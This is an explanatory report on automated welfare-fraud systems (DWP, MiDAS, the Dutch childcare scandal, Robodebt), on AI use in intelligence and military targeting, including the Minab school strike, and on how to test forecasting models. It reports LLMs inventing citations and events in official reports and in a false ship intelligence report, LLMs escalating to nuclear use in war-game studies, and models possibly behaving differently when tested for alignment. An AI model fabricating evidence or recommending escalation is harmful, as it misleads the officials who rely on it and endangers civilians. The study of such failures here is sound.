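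The savings from DWP's anti-fraud model are small. Caseworkers rejected about 7,000 flagged requests for advances over three years, according to Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, while DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. The National Audit Office puts the three-year saving at £4.4 million, or roughly £630 per rejected request. DWP cannot separate the model's cost from its other spending on data analysis, so it is unclear whether the model has paid for itself.

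The model also flags some groups too often. It was more likely to refer claimants aged 45 and over than those aged 35 to 44, and its referrals of the older group were less likely to be right. The evidence on nationality is harder to interpret, because the model referred foreign nationals more often than UK nationals, but caseworkers rejected the same share of referrals in both groups. Referrals were therefore about as accurate for foreign nationals as for UK nationals, but a larger share of honest foreign claimants had to find extra documents.

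DWP assured the IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, that the model does not use nationality itself as a risk factor. Other factors that correlate with nationality could still produce the difference. DWP could not test for bias by race, sex or disability because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gets a clearer benefit from a model that looks for claimants in danger. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, an official record from October 2025, describes software that searches about 2 million messages a month for words that suggest a risk of harm. Only 15.3% of the messages it flags are urgent, almost the same share as in the invented fraud screen. But here a flag only moves a message up the queue, and staff still read every message. A false alarm therefore takes little of their time,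 and they read any urgent message the software misses in its normal turn.

The model replaced manual flagging that took more than 24 hours. It finds 79.7% of urgent messages, though this figure may be too high. The staff who labelled the original data flagged only messages with particular key words, so they probably labelled some urgent messages as non-urgent.

DWP's largest review programme shows how much the choice of target matters. Between August 2022 and March 2025, staff reviewed 1.15 million Universal Credit claims, most of them chosen by data-based rules. DWP estimates that the reviews saved £581 million, or about £505 per claim, including future overpayments that it assumes would have continued. In 2024–25, 20% of the claims reviewed were incorrect, compared with 24% in the random sample, but the programme was looking for large errors, while the random sample also counted trivial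 ones.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Other governments have used software to accuse people as well as to choose whose claims to check. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. One of the contractors had recommended automation partly because it thought staff were too reluctant to find claimants guilty of fraud.

In its *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explains that MiDAS followed fixed rules. It compared benefit records with the wages that employers reported each quarter, and if an employer gave no weekly breakdown, it spread the wages evenly over 13 weeks. If someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight, MiDAS would assign $500 in wages to every week, so an honest claim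 would look like eight weeks of hidden earnings.

The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. It found claimants guilty by default if they did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. It also found them guilty if they denied lying but chose "I needed the money" as the reason. For overpayments of $500 or more, the penalty was four times the overpayment. One claimant received a demand for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. If people did not pay, the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

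Staff handled many of the cases. They could open an investigation, record a reply and make the fraud decision, and their screens showed which steps the software had carried out. But they followed the same decision rules as MiDAS, which could not establish whether a claimant had meant to deceive.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the agency reports that it reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had resolved and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. The investigators let thousands of wrong findings through, but the gap between the two rates does not measure how much they helped, because their group may have contained stronger cases to begin with.

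Partway through the review, wage averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff had in effect accepted the software's estimate as evidence of what people had earned.

The better estimate of MiDAS's error rate for findings resolved by computer is 85%. Many accounts give 93%, but that figure comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). Most of the people cleared in the full review had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud.

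The errors lasted for nearly two years partly because many claimants did not know about the accusations. MiDAS kept sending letters to addresses where earlier mail had been returned, and it sent emails that did not mention fraud. Some people found out only after the 30-day appeal deadline had passed. Those who did appeal joined a queue that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015 (FOX 17, 2016). The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions that August, four months after claimants sued.

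It later set out to refund more than $20.8 million. The system had cost $47 million, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. The agency's director, Dale (2023), put the price of a replacement at $78 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros each in childcare benefit. The algorithm that many accounts blame does not seem to have selected most of the victims, and staff decided every case it did select.

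The algorithm was a risk model that the benefits agency ran every month from April 2013 to November 2019 on new and changed applications for rent and childcare benefit. It scored them by the risk of inaccuracy, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) notes, but in practice officials confused this with the risk of fraud. Staff checked the applications with the highest scores against the legal requirements, while new applicants had to wait for their money.

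The agency later studied how staff had treated these people, in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The model had selected almost 93,000 applications, and staff had reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of them. Staff could also cut a benefit because someone had failed to send the right papers, so these cuts don't necessarily show that the model worked well. In a sample of 600 childcare applications the model had selected, staff had asked for information in 448 cases and received no complete reply in 221. They sent a reminder in only 71 of those cases, so a parent who missed one letter could lose the benefit.

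The study found no sign that staff treated people selected by the model more harshly than people selected in other ways. In the comparison group for childcare benefit, staff sent reminders in only 14 of 197 cases. The agency was examining its own conduct, though two outside professors checked the design and results. It did not examine whether the model had selected the right people.

The model selected more than 80,000 people, about 5,500 of whom are recognised victims of the scandal. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, cites an estimate that 26,000 people were wrongly treated as deliberate frauds. These counts use different definitions, but they suggest that most victims came to the agency's attention in some other way.

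The model did discriminate, and in 2020 the Dutch privacy regulator ruled that its use of nationality was unlawful. But the files in the agency's sample didn't include nationality, so a caseworker could have followed the rules on every application without noticing that foreigners were over-represented in the sample.

The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), traced the wider failure to laws, budgets and courts. It found that the law blurred the difference between fraud and mistakes, and that agencies had a financial incentive to look for fraud because they counted on the money they would recover. Administrative courts knew how badly the policy was hurting people but did not protect them. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. According to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024), the privacy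 regulator said three years later that "very little has changed".

### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt used a simple averaging rule, not AI. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government compared the income welfare recipients reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. It spread the annual figure evenly over the year, much as MiDAS spread wages over a quarter.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, and claimed benefits for the other half while earning nothing. The rule would spread that income evenly over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. The student would then appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, and the rule would produce a debt.

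The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'* explains that the debt notices went out without human oversight, so no official looked for an obvious reason why someone's income might have varied. The recipient had to find the error, which could be very difficult because the scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, and few people keep payslips that long.

Officials had plenty of warning. In 2015 the responsible department suggested that averaging would require new legislation, but the caveat later disappeared from the proposal. The royal commission that investigated the scheme found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, allowed the cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why. Morrison rejects the finding, according to The New Daily's *Scott Morrison rejects findings he misled government during Robodebt inception* (2023). Community Legal Centres Australia's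 *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that tribunals repeatedly decided against averaging. The government applied those decisions only to the individual cases and kept the scheme going until November 2019.

By then it had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023), and a 2020 settlement with the victims came to A$1.2 billion. Mothers told the commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

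Robodebt lasted for four years even though anyone with a calculator could have explained its results. Explaining how an AI model reaches its results, which people often worry is impossible, helps only if someone with the power to stop the system is willing to act on the explanation. A more complex model would have made Robodebt's error harder to prove, but the people receiving the notices would still have had to disprove a debt that no official had checked.

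### Invented evidence in official reports

Policy advice has long depended on models too. The Department for Work and Pensions (2026) lists the models that support its decisions, including one that forecasts spending on an employment programme. Officials can later compare such a forecast with what the programme cost. They have no equivalent test for a report drafted with an LLM, in which an invented source looks just like a real one.

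In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. Deloitte's report, dated July 2025, cited academic papers that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment, according to Paoli (2025). It contained more than a dozen fake references and did not mention AI. A corrected version, published in October, disclosed that Deloitte had used tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to BusinessNow.

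Neither Deloitte nor the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations caught the errors before publication, although looking up every reference would have taken far less time than the six-month review. A welfare academic noticed them and contacted a journalist, whose enquiry appears in correspondence the department released. Deloitte apologised and agreed to refund part of the $290,000 fee. The department had to correct the report again in February 2026. The fake references left officials unable to tell which recommendations had real evidence behind them, though they do not prove that the recommendations were wrong.

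A British police report also included an AI error. In October 2025, West Midlands Police advised a local safety group on whether fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match against Aston Villa in Birmingham. The force's written report described a recent match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. According to *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* by the chief inspector, Cooke (2026), an employee told the police inspectorate that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

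The safety group first decided against admitting the fans on 16 October, after an oral briefing that did not mention the invented match. The match appeared in a report for a second meeting on 24 October, which was supposed to consider the question afresh. The dates therefore don't support news stories that describe this error as the basis for the ban. Cooke thinks, however, that the inaccuracies in the force's written material would already have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation.

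Cooke lists eight inaccurate statements in the report and traces only one, the invented West Ham match, to AI. The report also said that Maccabi fans in Amsterdam had thrown members of the public into a river, but Dutch police said the person thrown into the water was a Maccabi fan. It said 5,000 officers had been deployed there, while the Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200. Cooke attributes the force's one-sided assessment partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The invented match would have fitted the force's existing beliefs about Maccabi fans.

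The force had an intelligence unit that could have checked the report, but some of the material never went through it. The chief constable told the inspectorate and Parliament that the force had not used AI, and later had to correct this. This suggests that senior officers did not know how their staff had gathered the evidence. The Jewish Chronicle reports that the chief constable has since retired and the force has paused its use of Copilot. An earlier pause would have prevented one of the eight errors.

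## Using AI in intelligence and military decisions

Armed forces and intelligence services use AI for some of the same jobs as a benefits office, such as ranking cases and summarising documents. They often have less time to check the results, and an opponent may be trying to deceive them. Some of their decisions, such as missile strikes, also can't be reversed on appeal the way a wrongful accusation of fraud can.

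### From raw data to a decision

AI can combine data from many sensors, so that a radar track, a drone video and an intercepted call appear at the same point on a map. It can also nominate and rank targets. An LLM can summarise thousands of intelligence reports for a minister, estimate how likely an enemy is to attack within a month, or play the role of a foreign leader in a crisis exercise.

A person can check part of this work in minutes.

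| Work done by AI | What a person can check in minutes | What takes much longer |
|---|---|---|
| Combining sensor data | The date of the latest image, and whether two sensors agree | Whether older database entries are still true |
| Nominating and ranking targets | Whether the site is on a no-strike list, and how it looks in a recent image | Who uses the building, and whether destroying it would help to win the war |
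| Summarising reports | Whether the cited report supports the main claim | Whether the summary omits a report that contradicts it |
| Estimating likelihoods | Whether the evidence is recent and relevant | Whether the model is calibrated, which takes many past forecasts |
| Simulating an opponent | Whether the model gives the same answer when asked again | Whether the real leader would act that way |

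Speed is easiest to justify where a false alarm does little harm. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a serving Air Force officer, cites a general who credits AI with getting threat intelligence to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. A false warning may make a crew turn away unnecessarily, whereas wrongly identifying a target can get the people who live there killed.

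### Maven in the war on Iran

The US military's main system for this work is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) explains that Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, then classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans. Maven used Anthropic's Claude, an LLM, to rank targets by strategic importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer who starts from such a draft reads the argument for the strike before looking for reasons against it.

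The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days. Maven helped US forces choose the most important targets and the weapons to use, according to officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

A longer list of targets does not necessarily bring victory closer. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, who thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. By July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking US forces in late November.

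### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), though other counts differ slightly. The article includes Bloomberg's interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation and is the fullest account so far of what went wrong.

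The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the compound, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. But the US military still classified the site as a Guard facility. Planners entered it into Maven with that label, and it became a recommended target for the first day.

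O'Connor summarises press reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. "Ignored" may be the wrong word for the best-documented warning, because the people who approved the strike may never have seen it. An analyst noticed the changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database. Reading the target file more carefully would not have revealed the analyst's note, but a recent image would have shown the playground.

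The evidence of over-reliance is that some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why staff expected this. Palantir denies that its software was at fault. It says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, as Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* also reports. Both accounts can be true, because the software could have worked as designed while staff relied on a check that nobody had built. According to a person familiar with the work, Palantir has since added such a check, which has already caught some anomalies.

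Nothing published so far shows that AI chose the school by itself, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out. Former military officials have blamed people for feeding Maven old data. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The database had mislabelled the building before Maven processed it, so Maven's object recognition, which is correct about 60% of the time, does not explain the error.

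The Pentagon had also removed people who might have asked about the building. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams that work to prevent civilian deaths by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory, and it is uncertain whether a review would have caught the mistake.

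These details come from anonymous officials, and the Pentagon's findings could change this account. Its investigation began in March and was nearly complete months before the officials spoke in September. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold the findings until after the elections on 3 November. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November. United Nations investigators have concluded that the United States failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

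### How much time there was to check each target

A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams reviewed targets in parallel around the clock, each team would handle 50 and have just under 29 minutes for each:

Minutes per target = teams × 1,440 / targets per day

A team that had to check the imagery, the use of the site, the civilians nearby, the weapon and the legal case would have less than six minutes for each. Giving every target two hours would take 84 teams. Over the full 38 days the pace was slower, at about 340 targets a day, so each of 20 teams would have had about 84 minutes per target.

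These averages are for a review that keeps pace with the strikes, but much of the actual review probably happened earlier. Planners drew up the first day's list before the war, and analysts may have studied some of the sites for years. The officials say that the order for an overwhelming assault shortened the time for finalising targets, and that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. They have not said how many people reviewed the Minab site or for how long. The arithmetic shows how many reviewers a commander would need to promise a careful review at that pace, but without those details it cannot show that the actual review was careless.

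More time would have helped only if the reviewers had used it to look at new evidence. With a recent satellite image, they could have seen the football pitch in ten minutes. But they might have spent a whole day comparing the target file with the database it came from and missed the error, because the two matched.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. An AI tool that copies the existing process can make the same error faster. Lewis worries less about whether a person or a machine decides than about whether anyone checks the results afterwards. Even if 99.5% of the targets were correct, 1,000 strikes would include five mistakes, and planners who never looked for them could make the same mistakes the next day.

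### The false report about a Chinese ship

AI can also create false intelligence, not just pass on old errors. In spring 2026 the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which relays a CNN investigation, describes how the report came about.

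An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found the mistake. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false", though CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

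The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Officers would probably have questioned a pasted chatbot answer, but they are used to trusting reports in the official format, which normally suggests that a trained analyst has weighed the sources. An LLM can reproduce the layout and tone in seconds, even if no one has weighed the sources.

This case is more encouraging than Minab because someone checked in time, but the check came very late, and the accounts do not explain what prompted it. Intelligence experts cited in the Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* say the US government has no single set of standards for verifying these tools' output.

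### How intelligence services express uncertainty

Intelligence services have standards for telling readers how sure they are. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote it, later asked colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent's account of the episode, argued for tying such phrases to numbers.

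American agencies now do this. Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2015, gives seven ranges.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Allies do not all use the same probability scale. Britain's uses "realistic possibility" for roughly 40% to 50%, a range the American scale splits between "unlikely" and "roughly even chance". An LLM that merges British and American reports could easily change their meaning while keeping their words.

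The directive also separates likelihood from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. An analyst might have high confidence in a candidate's 50% chance of winning an election, because many good polls agree, but low confidence in a 50% chance of a coup in a country with few sources. One new report should change the coup estimate much more than the election estimate. To avoid confusing readers, the directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

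Uncertainty also accumulates when one judgement depends on another. Suppose an analyst thinks it 70% likely that a ship is carrying a certain alloy. If it is, the analyst sees an 85% chance that the alloy is meant for a weapons programme, and if so, an 80% chance that the ship will unload it within a week. The chance that all three are true is 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.80, or about 48%. Each step is "likely" or "very likely", but the full account has only a roughly even chance of being true, and a summary that omits the qualifiers would present it as fact.

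An LLM can follow all these rules on wording and still be badly calibrated.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have put LLMs in charge of imaginary countries to see what they would do or recommend in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes the best-known early experiment. In it, five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, ran the countries for 14 simulated days. Each turn, the models chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences.

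*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all five models escalated at first, and that the researchers found no predictable pattern in when they did so. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that violent and nuclear actions were rare but occurred with most of the models.

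Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer contest in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

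Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. Nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but the accident rule caused two of those after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme, though still very aggressive, action.

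GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A test without time pressure would have made it look safe. However, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects. The sample is also small, because each model played only 14 times, counting both sides of its match against itself.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models for advice instead of running a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences to some prompts, such as a warning that the state's survival was at risk. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times.

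In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and each model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. The average was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. This gap may reflect the two countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than a bias.

The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would not know that the next answer might be the opposite. Asking several times would reveal the inconsistency, but consistent answers are not necessarily cautious. Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also chose nuclear use most often.

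Payne's models used nuclear weapons far more often than those of Jensen and colleagues, partly because a game gives a model many chances to do so. Payne's games averaged about 16 moves. A model that chose nuclear use in 2% of its moves would have a 28% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁶) of doing so at least once in a game of that length, which is still well below 64%. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the models, the available options and an opponent that keeps escalating. Because the results depend so much on the design, they are a poor forecast of a real crisis.

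There are other reasons not to read these experiments as forecasts. Every one of Payne's games ended with a winner, while real leaders can both gain from a settlement. Jensen and colleagues gave the models a fixed list of options that left out steps such as consulting allies. In a small follow-up that let models reject the list, they did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Models may also respond differently when they are being tested, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) indicates. All the models named here are also older than the best ones now available.

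Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues compared the models with people in the same scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues did so in an earlier war game about a crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. The experiments are most useful as tests of a possible adviser. They show that its advice can change when it faces a deadline, advises a different country or is run again. Whether officers would follow that advice is a separate question. Horowitz and Kahn studied it with members of the public, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) studied it with 236 American cadets.

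### Commitments to human control

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It neither requires a person to approve every target nor sets a minimum time for review. The directive applies to weapon systems, whereas Maven recommends targets that people then attack with separate weapons.

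Cooper says humans keep the final authority over what to strike and when, and no press account of Minab suggests otherwise. But requiring a person to decide would not have corrected the database.

Governments have made firmer promises about nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use them. Such a promise can still allow AI to shape the information a leader receives. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States made a broader promise to keep humans involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision.

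Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, but accounts of what they agreed differ. Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, so it will be hard to hold either government to it.

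## Testing a model before relying on it

Before relying on a model, an organisation should state which decision the model will inform, choose a baseline to compare it with, score both on events from after the model's training data ends, and check whether the model's forecasts are calibrated. It should then run the model live for a while without acting on the output.

### The decision and the baseline

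The credit committee that may hedge a $100 million loan wants to know how likely the manufacturer is to default within a year. It should test the model on one-year default forecasts for similar companies, since a model's success at forecasting elections would be little evidence that it can forecast defaults. The committee should also decide before the test what result would persuade it to use the model, because almost any model looks good on some measure if people can choose the measure afterwards.

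The baseline is whatever the organisation would use without the model. For the committee, that might be its existing scoring model, its analysts' estimates or a default probability inferred from the price of a credit default swap.

An early result from ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasting, shows why the baseline matters. Some of the test's questions come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price serves as a forecast. In the first published results, the best LLM system had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.109 on these questions, even though its prompt included the market price. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) calculate in *AIA Forecaster* that the price alone scored 0.0965, so the system would have done better by giving the price as its forecast.

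### Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster

In a November 2025 report, Alur, Stadie and their co-authors at Bridgewater's AIA Labs describe an unusually thorough test of an LLM forecasting system.

For each question, the AIA Forecaster starts ten agents that work separately. Each agent searches the news, uses what it finds to choose its next search, and gives a probability with its reasons. The agents often disagree, because one has missed an important article or started from the wrong base rate (how often such events usually happen). A supervisor agent reads all ten answers, identifies the disagreements and runs further searches to settle them. The system uses the supervisor's revised forecast if the supervisor reports high confidence in it, and otherwise uses the average of the ten. A final formula moves the result away from 50% to correct for excessive caution.

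The supervisor's searches improve its forecasts. Before the final correction, the simple average scored 0.1140 on ForecastBench, and the supervisor improved this to 0.1125. A supervisor that could read the ten answers but not search scored 0.1168, worse than the average, because it gave too much weight to outliers.

Alur and colleagues compared the full system with superforecasters, who have a tested record of unusually accurate forecasts, and with market prices.

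| Question set | Questions | AIA Forecaster | Superforecasters | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, original set | 498 | 0.1076 | 0.1110 | – |
| ForecastBench, updated set | 602 | 0.1099 | 0.1152 | – |
| ForecastBench, market questions only | 76 | 0.0753 | 0.0740 | 0.0965 |
| Harder market questions | 1,610 | 0.1258 | – | 0.1106 |

On the original set, the system's lead over the superforecasters is too small to be strong evidence that it is more accurate. If the two were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. The comparison also slightly favours the system, because the superforecasters' score of 0.1110 was not corrected for caution. However, the system stayed ahead when the researchers applied the same kind of correction to both, even at the strength that suited the superforecasters best.

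The harder questions came from busy prediction markets on politics, economics and technology, and are closer to what a fund or ministry would ask. On these questions, the system's average squared error was 14% larger than the market's. This result matters more to a fund than the tie with superforecasters, because a fund can profit only from what the price does not already reflect. The system may still add some information, since a blend of its forecasts and the market's scored 0.106, slightly better than the price alone.

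The 1,610 questions also provide less evidence than 1,610 independent questions would. They cover 322 markets, each at five dates, and forecasts of the same event tend to be right or wrong together.

### Foreknowledge bias

These tests used past events, so the answers were already on the internet when the system made its forecasts. This exposes the tests to look-ahead bias, which Bridgewater's team calls foreknowledge bias.

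A model's training data can include information from after the forecast date. Bridgewater's team built the system on OpenAI's o3 model and gives two dates for the end of o3's training data, October 2023 and May 2024, both earlier than the questions. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better than o3 on the harder questions, but its training data may run to March 2025, and some of those questions called for a forecast as of January 2025. Testers can therefore use only events from the short period between the end of a model's training data and the present, and they have to start again with each new model.

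Search results are harder to control. The team told a search service to ignore everything after 21 July 2024 and asked about shares in Tapestry, a fashion company. The service returned the share price from July 2025, which it had taken from a live display on a web page. Another search, about a chess player's ranking, returned a Wikipedia article that someone had updated with the following year's results.

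To measure how often search results leaked, the team had another LLM examine 4,411 of them, and it flagged 236 as possible leaks. People then checked 502 results by hand. Of the 81 flagged results in that sample, only 16 were real leaks, and the LLM had missed nine leaks among the other 421. The team estimated from these figures that about 1.65% of all search results leaked.

The true rate may be higher. Flagged results made up 16% of the hand-checked sample but only 5% of the full set, and the team's calculation does not adjust for the difference. If unflagged results in the full set leaked at the same rate as in the sample, 9 in 421, the overall rate would be about 3.1%.

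The leaks that the LLM found had little effect on the score. Removing every flagged response raised the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Setting the forecast to 50% on every question that had at least five flags raised it to 0.1166. Neither check removes leaks that the LLM missed.

A leak can matter much more with a different model. When the team built the system on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, it scored 0.1076 on the harder questions and appeared to beat the market. A buyer who compared models by score alone would have chosen this one. But 17% of its search queries had leaked information about the outcome, affecting 57% of the questions.

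### Checking calibration

An average score can hide a consistent error, so the next step is to group forecasts by probability and count how often the events happened. In this invented example, a model has made 800 forecasts. The last column shows how much each count would typically vary by chance, which is √(n × p × (1 − p)) for n independent forecasts at probability p.

| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Events expected | Events observed | Typical effect of luck |
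|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 6 | ±4 |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 36 | ±6 |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 164 | ±6 |
| 90% | 200 | 180 | 194 | ±4 |

The model's forecasts are too cautious, all closer to 50% than the observed frequencies. Its Brier score would have improved from a respectable-looking 0.098 to 0.088 if its forecasts had matched those frequencies.

Alur and colleagues found this pattern in LLMs. In one case, o3 was asked for the chance that a swimming record that had stood for 14 years would survive another month. It put the chance of the record surviving any given week above 99%, then lowered its forecast to 97%, partly in case someone edited the Wikipedia page.

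Calibration can also vary by subject. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, that year. AI then solved one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this as part of a pattern in which forecasters underestimate AI progress every year. One miss at 5% proves little, but a long run of misses in the same direction suggests that good average calibration across all subjects would not justify trusting these forecasters on AI. A bank should likewise check its model's calibration on manufacturers separately from other borrowers if it has enough cases.

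### Running the model live without acting on it

A live trial removes foreknowledge bias because the outcomes have not happened when the model makes its forecasts. It can also reveal practical faults, such as a data feed that arrives late. The bank should store each forecast with its date and keep it from the committee making the decisions, so that the committee's judgements remain an independent baseline.

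Bridgewater's team ran a short trial of this kind in August 2025. Of the markets it sampled over seven nights, 64 had closed by 26 August. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.1002 on these, against 0.1111 for the market price, but the sample was too small to establish a difference. Markets that close within days may also be easier to forecast than the questions most organisations care about.

The trial showed much more clearly that the system needed search. Without it, the system scored 0.3609, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. An organisation therefore needs to test the whole system it will use, including the search service, and test it again if a supplier replaces any part.

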